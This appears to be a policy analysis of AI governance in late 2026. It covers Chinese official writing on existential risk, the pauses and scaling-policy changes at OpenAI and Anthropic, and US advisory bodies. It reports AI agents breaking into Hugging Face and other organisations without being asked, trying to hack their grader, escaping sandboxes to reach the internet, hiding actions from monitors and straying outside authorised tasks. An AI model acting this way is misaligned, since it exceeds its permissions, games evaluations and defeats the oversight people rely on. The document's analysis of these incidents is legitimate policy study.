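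Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from outside firms, according to The Straits Times, and provide for researchers to test open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside the companies, as Anthropic has. For now, outsiders learn a good deal about Chinese models by testing the published weights, but only after a company has finished and released a model.

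Meng argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can look for faults. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's engineers wanted AI to help them analyse the attack. The safeguards on several closed models got in the way, so the engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers. This is a fair example of openness helping defenders. But a developer can't recall weights after publishing them, and anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards. If a later model proved able to evade human control, open release would make it almost impossible to contain.

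### The Qiushi article of November 2026

On 16 November Qiushi, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so its editors may have had the summit in mind.

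Analysts disagree about what the article means. Some may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand its central term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could describe any period of rapid progress, not only AI that keeps improving itself. On either reading, the article is explicit about the threat to human survival.

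An expert commentary on the 2025 safety framework, published on the internet regulator's website, had already mentioned threats to human survival and AI "breaking loose". Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had also argued that safety should come first, in a February 2026 discussion of superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

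In the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, Qiushi's website had published an essay that came close to the November warning, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026). The essay explained Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. It cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of completely losing control of AI at 10 to 20 percent, as well as the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real. But it ruled out refusing to develop or use AI, and blamed the incident on American policy, which it said left too much to the market.

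So the main new thing about the November article was its authority. Zhong's essay shows how a Party writer can take the danger seriously without wanting to slow down. If the danger comes from careless companies and weak government, China can regard itself as well placed to manage it. Among the attitudes of leaders described earlier, this is confidence rather than disbelief or a knowing gamble. A serious accident with a Chinese model might do more to change minds in Beijing than one with an American model, because it would be harder to explain away.

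Other officials mostly didn't take up the new language in the next two weeks, though one would expect them to if the Party had changed its policy. On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the security services, wrote on the front page of Study Times about new threats to national security. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he discussed faked videos, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms, and wanted to use more AI to detect such threats. Zhang's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), published in People's Daily on 1 December, did list systems that escape control among the risks. Zhang, who runs a regional academy of social sciences, proposed audits, entry rules for high-risk uses and people ready to step in when a system fails. These would be real restrictions, but Zhang didn't repeat the warning about survival or suggest a slower pace.

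Xi's own article in the next issue of Qiushi was about the internet. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平：过不了互联网这关就无法长期执政 非危言耸听* reports that he wanted clear labels on AI-generated content and action against the misuse of new technology. The article is weak evidence of his reaction to the November warning, since it was a speech he had given a year earlier. Two weeks is also a short time for a policy change to show.

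China's security ministry seems to worry more about the regime's security than about AI escaping human control. In September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. It doesn't mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), Chen put the regime's security first among six risks, warning that hostile forces could use foreign models to spread harmful messages. He also worried about attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying and export controls. If the Party fears for its hold on power, it may regulate AI strictly and still do little to keep AI under human control.

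State media have also treated proposals to slow down as an American trick. The nationalist newspaper Global Times wrote in September that Dario Amodei's plan to pace AI development had a hidden agenda against China, since he also wanted to keep American chips from Chinese companies. A New York Times opinion article in late November predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* called this fiction and contrasted China's steady progress with the American debate over whether to slow down "arbitrarily".

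On the available evidence, China's leaders see great economic value in AI and allow people to discuss the risk of catastrophe in their most authoritative journal, but they have barely slowed frontier development because of that risk. Scientists such as Zeng have helped bring the danger to public attention, though there is no sign yet that their advice has changed the pace. The government appears to want to catch up and to believe it can manage the danger.

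### If Beijing thought the United States was about to win

Whatever restraint China shows may depend on its leaders not believing that a decisive American advantage is close. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, relays a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that if they came to believe this, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead, which Amodei wants in order to allow time for safety work, could make China think it was running out of time to act.

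A dominant United States could force the Communist Party from power, so Chinese leaders would probably accept a high risk to avoid defeat.

China's response to smaller American advantages suggests that it wouldn't begin with war. When Chen Yixin warned in September that models such as Mythos could endanger Chinese infrastructure, he called for stronger AI security in all areas. Fu Xiaoqiang accuses unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals. He recommends less dependence on foreign technology, stockpiles of strategic materials and more research, although he also tells officials to prepare for the worst case.

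A more frightened leadership would probably do these things on a much larger scale. It could pool the companies' scarce chips in a single national project, stop the release of open weights and relax any rules that were in the way. Stalin's crash programme after Hiroshima is a precedent. China could also step up espionage. The Straits Times reports that Washington already accuses China of stealing AI technology and that Beijing calls the accusation groundless. China could also protect its nuclear deterrent with the kind of countermeasures Fearon describes.

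China's leadership might think these steps were too slow. It could then turn to sabotage, probably starting with cyberattacks, because it could deny responsibility for them and stop them if the United States threatened to retaliate. It might offer an agreement at the same time, which would be far less harmful than a war if both sides could verify compliance.

An attack on Taiwan seems much less likely as a response to AI alone. The island makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would damage the American AI programme. But American data centres would still have the chips already installed, and those would be the ones that mattered if success were only months away. An attack would also risk nuclear war with a country that Beijing believed was about to become far stronger. Chinese leaders who already wanted to take Taiwan might still see American AI as a reason to act sooner.

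They might also get the timing badly wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike missiles or aircraft, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was ahead. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make each side quicker to attack in a crisis. The weaker side might also let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, so that an attack on its leaders couldn't prevent retaliation.

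China's official view of AI as merely a tool of production may postpone this fear. It makes Chinese leaders less likely to panic over each new American model and, for now, less likely to launch a preventive attack. But if they held this view until the evidence against it was overwhelming, they could change their minds only when gradual measures no longer seemed enough.

American policy gives Chinese leaders little reassurance. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should extend its lead so that it could slow down without falling behind. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese leaders would also struggle to find out whether the United States would stop short of dominance.

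## The AI companies: when they slowed down and when they did not

Qian asked in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down. The same question applies to the companies that build frontier AI. In 2026 the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work for between eleven days and at least six weeks. But in February that year Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, because it feared that competitors would carry on.

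### Promises that depend on competitors

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company also committed to pausing development. The pledge was worded a little more weakly than its reputation suggests. Anthropic wrote that its system of levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But the pledge applied whatever other developers did.

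Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February with version 3.0, which has no such pledge. The company explained its reasons in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

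The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks a developer with such AI should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research on security, central records of all critical development work, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It will try to meet the stricter standard when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting it too. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

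This is the reasoning of a government that races because it believes its rival will create the danger anyway. It can be sound, but it depends on a guess about what others will do. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge in advance. If every developer is cautious only when the others are, each can point to the others and none has to stop.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay written in a personal capacity, an Anthropic employee defends the change, pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. A commenter on the essay replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling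 Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the commitment as broken. The policy's detailed terms support the employee. But a company that recruits people on its reputation for safety kept this promise only until it expected that doing so would put it at a disadvantage against competitors, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on voluntary promises.

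Other developers had already allowed themselves similar flexibility. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent policy. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise much. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a rival has released such a system.

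Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month provides for stopping development, but only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Meta might therefore continue developing a model that is no more dangerous than one a competitor has already released. xAI's August 2025 policy looks the weakest. It used dishonesty as a measure of loss of control, and its limit allowed a model to lie in just under half the cases on one test.

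### The pauses of July to September 2026

The Hugging Face attack had the greatest effect on what the companies did next. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, although nobody had asked them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents did little damage, but OpenAI did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

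Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The table shows what the two companies held back over the following weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks in simulated settings, called environments, and gets rewards for success.

| Company and month | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What followed |
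|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | The three break-ins during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | In November the company put off training its next large model |
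| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Training restarted on 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests | The public release planned for October | OpenAI set no new date | OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November |

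*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the August pause to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. A month later, a research model still reached the internet by exploiting a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this second escape to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which is about when an eleven-day pause ending on 1 October must have begun.

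OpenAI used those eleven days to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for the agents to escape undetected by its monitors. The pause was productive, but the findings were alarming because the company had been training its best models inside these systems until the previous week.

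OpenAI decided for itself when to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses from a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

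When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited less than two months for a better model. OpenAI had already released Astra 6.2 and a companion model by 26 November, when thezvi summed up the news in *AI #196*. A company can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, which is where self-improvement would happen.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He called this "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of a letter from AI company employees that his essay links to. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as disobedient as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars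 of damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or sabotage. Now there is plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He asked for three steps, which the companies and governments have taken to very different degrees.

| Step | What Amodei asked for | By early December 2026 |
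|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check that it keeps its commitments, and report incidents | Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has promised to match it |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with legal help from governments | The White House Accord provides for common standards but sets no limit on pace |
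| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to check them | The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents |

Amodei attached the condition that democracies must keep their lead. He presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up that lead or commercial advantage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, improving defences against model theft, and acting against companies that train their own systems on the outputs of American models without permission. The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety, except that Amodei would also slow the rival down.

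Other chief executives agreed quickly, though mostly in general terms. Altman said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would leave out most of what Amodei wanted, because the feedback he fears occurs when companies use their models internally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

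Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was less keen. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

Google has shown little outward sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Releases don't reliably show how fast a company is training its next model, but Google has announced no pause comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

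A joint limit on the pace of AI development would need a measure of progress that everyone accepts. In October Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. The following month OpenAI published figures for how much its pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) had improved. It used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and asked its competitors to publish their own figures. Even if they do, the figures would not include gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later.

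### The delays of November

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It also paused releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees were following them, and that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

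Anthropic waited because it judged that its next model needed better protection than the company could yet provide. This delay looks much like what its old scaling policy had called for, and in November the company was stricter than its February promise required. But the delay was voluntary and Anthropic can end it, whereas the old policy would at least have required the company to explain its decision.

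Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones, though it may use it for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a similar speed limit in federal law, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a general power to pace the frontier. His proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's.

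In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even if six more generations of Claude come between the start of full self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total twelve weeks. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison is fair to the waiting period alone, but it leaves out the six weeks and the frozen releases.

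A few hours after Amodei's statement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence (in the strict sense) should become relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their limits would apply at a later stage, so they need not slow anything down today. They point out that the September pause did real competitive harm.

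### Embarrassment, market position or conviction

The idea that the companies slow down only when an embarrassing incident becomes public fits the summer's events better than the autumn's. OpenAI's August pause came after Hugging Face had revealed the attack, and Anthropic announced its own pause a month after admitting to the three break-ins. In the autumn, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, and the public learned of the decision from the *Wall Street Journal*. Amodei says that no incident caused the November delay. The attack on Hugging Face probably still influenced both decisions, since Amodei gave it as a main reason for pacing. It seems to have changed what these executives thought their own models might do, after which they acted on weaker evidence.

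Alberto also mentions the suspicion that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming sale of shares. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history. An essay that made the company look responsible may have helped. The delay is harder to explain as marketing, because Amodei announced it eleven days after the sale, and Anthropic was giving up revenue by withholding new models while Google released four.

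The laws Amodei wants could still suit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the incumbents would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. These are reasonable worries about regulation in general. But if the law, like Anthropic's own rule, applied only to models that advance the frontier, the wait would fall mainly on whoever was ahead, and followers could use their new models at once and catch up.

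The evaluators' experience gives some support to the sceptics. Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily let outside evaluators in, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given them the full access of an employee, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The January decision will be the best test so far of Anthropic's motives. Google says its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents, so Anthropic can no longer count on a comfortable place at the front. If it finds its safeguards still inadequate, a second delay will hurt its competitive position more than the first did.

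### From weeks to a contest between states

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of such a lead over China, and the eleven days in September were 3 to 6 percent. The true loss is smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the time.

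The pauses are evidence of how these companies weigh safety against revenue and their rank among American developers. They chose safety several times and accepted moderate losses, which counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. But no pause came close to giving China the lead, and the people who ordered them knew it. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would expect to lose much more by pausing.

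Amodei's position shows how uncertain that choice is. He takes the danger seriously, but argues against stopping because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If the danger proved large while China was close behind, he could not honour both statements. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects safe development to be possible, or how he would find out that it wasn't. Amodei's attitude towards the risk is closest to confidence that it can be managed, and he can avoid the choice for as long as that confidence lasts.

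In its scaling policy, Anthropic decided that it could not bind itself to stop while less careful developers went on. Its competitors then were mostly other American companies with similar investors and subject to similar laws. American leaders trust China far less than Anthropic trusts OpenAI, so a president who believed AI would bring a decisive advantage would probably accept the same argument, having much more to fear from a rival than Anthropic did.

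Unlike Anthropic, a government can order every developer in the country to pause on the same day, so that none gains on the others, and can send inspectors to check. That would remove the reason American companies most often give for not slowing down further. It would not stop developers in China, so Washington would also need either an agreement with China or a lead large enough that American developers could pause and still be ahead.

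## Who advises the leaders: scientists, officials and company executives

A government could order every developer to pause at the same time, but somebody would first have to persuade its leader that the danger justified a pause. In October 2026 President Trump gave a task force 120 days to advise him on AI. None of its publicly named members is an AI scientist. In China, computer scientists have given lectures to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the lectures changed anything.

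### How a warning reaches the top

Scientists have the best chance of influencing a decision when they take part in it, because they can answer objections as they come up. No member of Oppenheimer's committee attended the seven-minute meeting in which Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and nobody there seems to have made the committee's main argument.

A standing council of advisers is further from the decision. A government may look bad if it formally asks the council a question and then ignores the answer, but the leader picks the members and often the questions. A testing institute can offer measurements of what a model did, which are harder to dismiss than opinions. To do this well, it needs access to models before release, staff who know how to test them, and freedom to report bad news.

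Private contact can be the quickest way for a scientist to reach a leader. Meselson knew Kissinger, and Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded Brezhnev. A leader may trust a private warning more because the adviser gains no publicity from it, but nobody else can check what the leader heard. Scientists without such contacts can write a public letter. This works mainly by changing what voters and legislators demand, but a leader can dismiss the signatories as political opponents.

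A warning should carry more weight if other people can check the evidence and the adviser has nothing to gain. Ovchinnikov succeeded without either advantage because he was telling the armed forces that they needed more weapons.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, using his new name for AI in general. He asked it to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of Americans, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of its four leaders:

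| Leader | Main post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence | Engineering degree, then law; chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law; solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's technology chief | Law degree; chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Law degree; managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

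Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Several of these people know the technology business well, but none has made a career in AI research.

This need not ruin the force's work. Kissinger wasn't a biologist, but Meselson credited him with a good review because he made every agency argue both for and against each option. It probably matters more whether anyone on the force has the job of arguing for a slower pace, and its leaders' public remarks aren't encouraging. When he took the post, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks (Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton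 named Trump's AI czar*), which the force had not yet studied.

Kupor told CNBC that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This is a reasonable objection to slowing down alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement under which China would slow down too. In the same interview, though, Kupor said the government shouldn't simply wait for companies to report that they had done their safety work, and should be able to check their claims itself.

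The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report is due by about 12 February 2027, though the charter allows an extension. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm excessive regulation could do. Officials expect companies to remain the main managers of risk, but the charter also proposes considering whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

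So far the force has mostly dealt with incidents. In the week of that meeting, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is responsible for building a system for developers to give early warning of such events. By 12 November he described some progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services might report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

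An incident reporting system would give officials technical evidence that they now get from the press or from executives. Developers have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong, so officials would still need somebody to judge how much worse the next generation of models could be.

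The force's authority is also temporary. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that it has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton's, but that it focuses on interference by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Its officials are therefore much better placed to warn Trump about people who misuse AI than about AI that nobody can control.

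### The President's science council

Trump's AI task force has commissioned a report on three areas of risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists them as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The third could include loss of control, a danger that Trump called a hoax in September. If the council interprets it that way, his own advisers will have to assess that danger.

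Sacks co-chairs the council and also takes part in the task force, so he can influence both the scientific assessment and how officials use it. He is an investor, and he reportedly made the phone call that led Trump to cancel the signing of the AI order in May. He accepts some precautions and has supported companies that choose to hold back models they find frightening. But he has already opposed government review of new models, which makes it harder to trust a report from his council that such review is unnecessary. If the council instead recommended strong rules, his name would make them harder for Trump to dismiss.

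Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, also came from the industry. He was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data and has sold AI to the Pentagon. In 2026 he gained a say over the government's only specialised centre for testing frontier models.

### A testing centre without a permanent director

The Commerce Department's testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that its scientists and engineers look for dangerous weaknesses in unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The companies take part voluntarily, and CAISSI has no power to demand a model or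 stop its release.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has lost staff, and by August it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, prompting members of Congress to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

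CAISI appointed Collin Burns as director in April 2026, but he left within days. According to a *Washington Post* account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, though an official claimed his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who heads the centre's parent institute, has also run the centre.

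Burns's removal points to a wider problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for one of a few companies. A government that hires them has to manage their conflicts of interest, but without them it will know less than the companies it is checking. Trump's administration has been less cautious about hiring investors, since Sacks and Kupor both came from venture capital.

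In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which quoted a White House official complaining about poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

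Supporters hope that this will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Test results would certainly reach the president more directly. Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the companies. The end of publication makes this fear more reasonable. If the centre published its results, Congress and outside scientists could at least see when the president had ignored them.

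Even a well-funded centre would have trouble assessing the risk that matters most here, which is losing control of AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that nobody has a standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only whether an agent finished its task, such as booking the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. The centre also concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A test can show that a model gives such help, but it can't easily show that a future model would escape human control. The government's best technical evidence will therefore probably be about dangers Trump already accepts.

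#### The British institute

Britain does this better but has fewer decisions to make. Its government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired researchers from leading developers. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has about $80 million a year if CAISSI's $10 million is an eighth of its budget. Its work on Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed that it can test Chinese models, not only American ones.

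But no British company is building models that compete with the best American ones, and even a prime minister who accepted everything the institute said couldn't order OpenAI or DeepSeek to pause. The institute can tell developers about flaws, which they may then fix, and share its findings with other governments. Britain's example shows that a state can build a strong technical adviser within a few years. It is less informative about whether a leader would follow advice that meant giving up first place, because Britain isn't in first place.

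### Executives and the idea of a race

Company leaders have better access to Trump than most scientists do, but that access hasn't always brought them influence. When Amodei, Altman and Musk supported a slower pace in September, Trump rejected the idea at once. Executives have had more influence when telling politicians that the United States had to move fast to beat China.

A group of researchers including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell has studied how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of their co-authors, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he told them that restricting American work on areas such as facial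 recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Companies that sold to the armed forces used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI.

Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". The Pentagon's request for AI money had already grown from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, another military supplier, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies stood to gain from the idea of a race, but their lobbying may not have produced the contracts, since AI was improving quickly and the Pentagon might have bought more of it anyway.

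In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to a WIRED investigation cited by Transformer, much of the work behind these controls came from a small group of people connected with the White House science office and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. The group included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared that November, senior officials grew more worried about AGI. Policy experts in Washington became interested in the possibility that it would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage.

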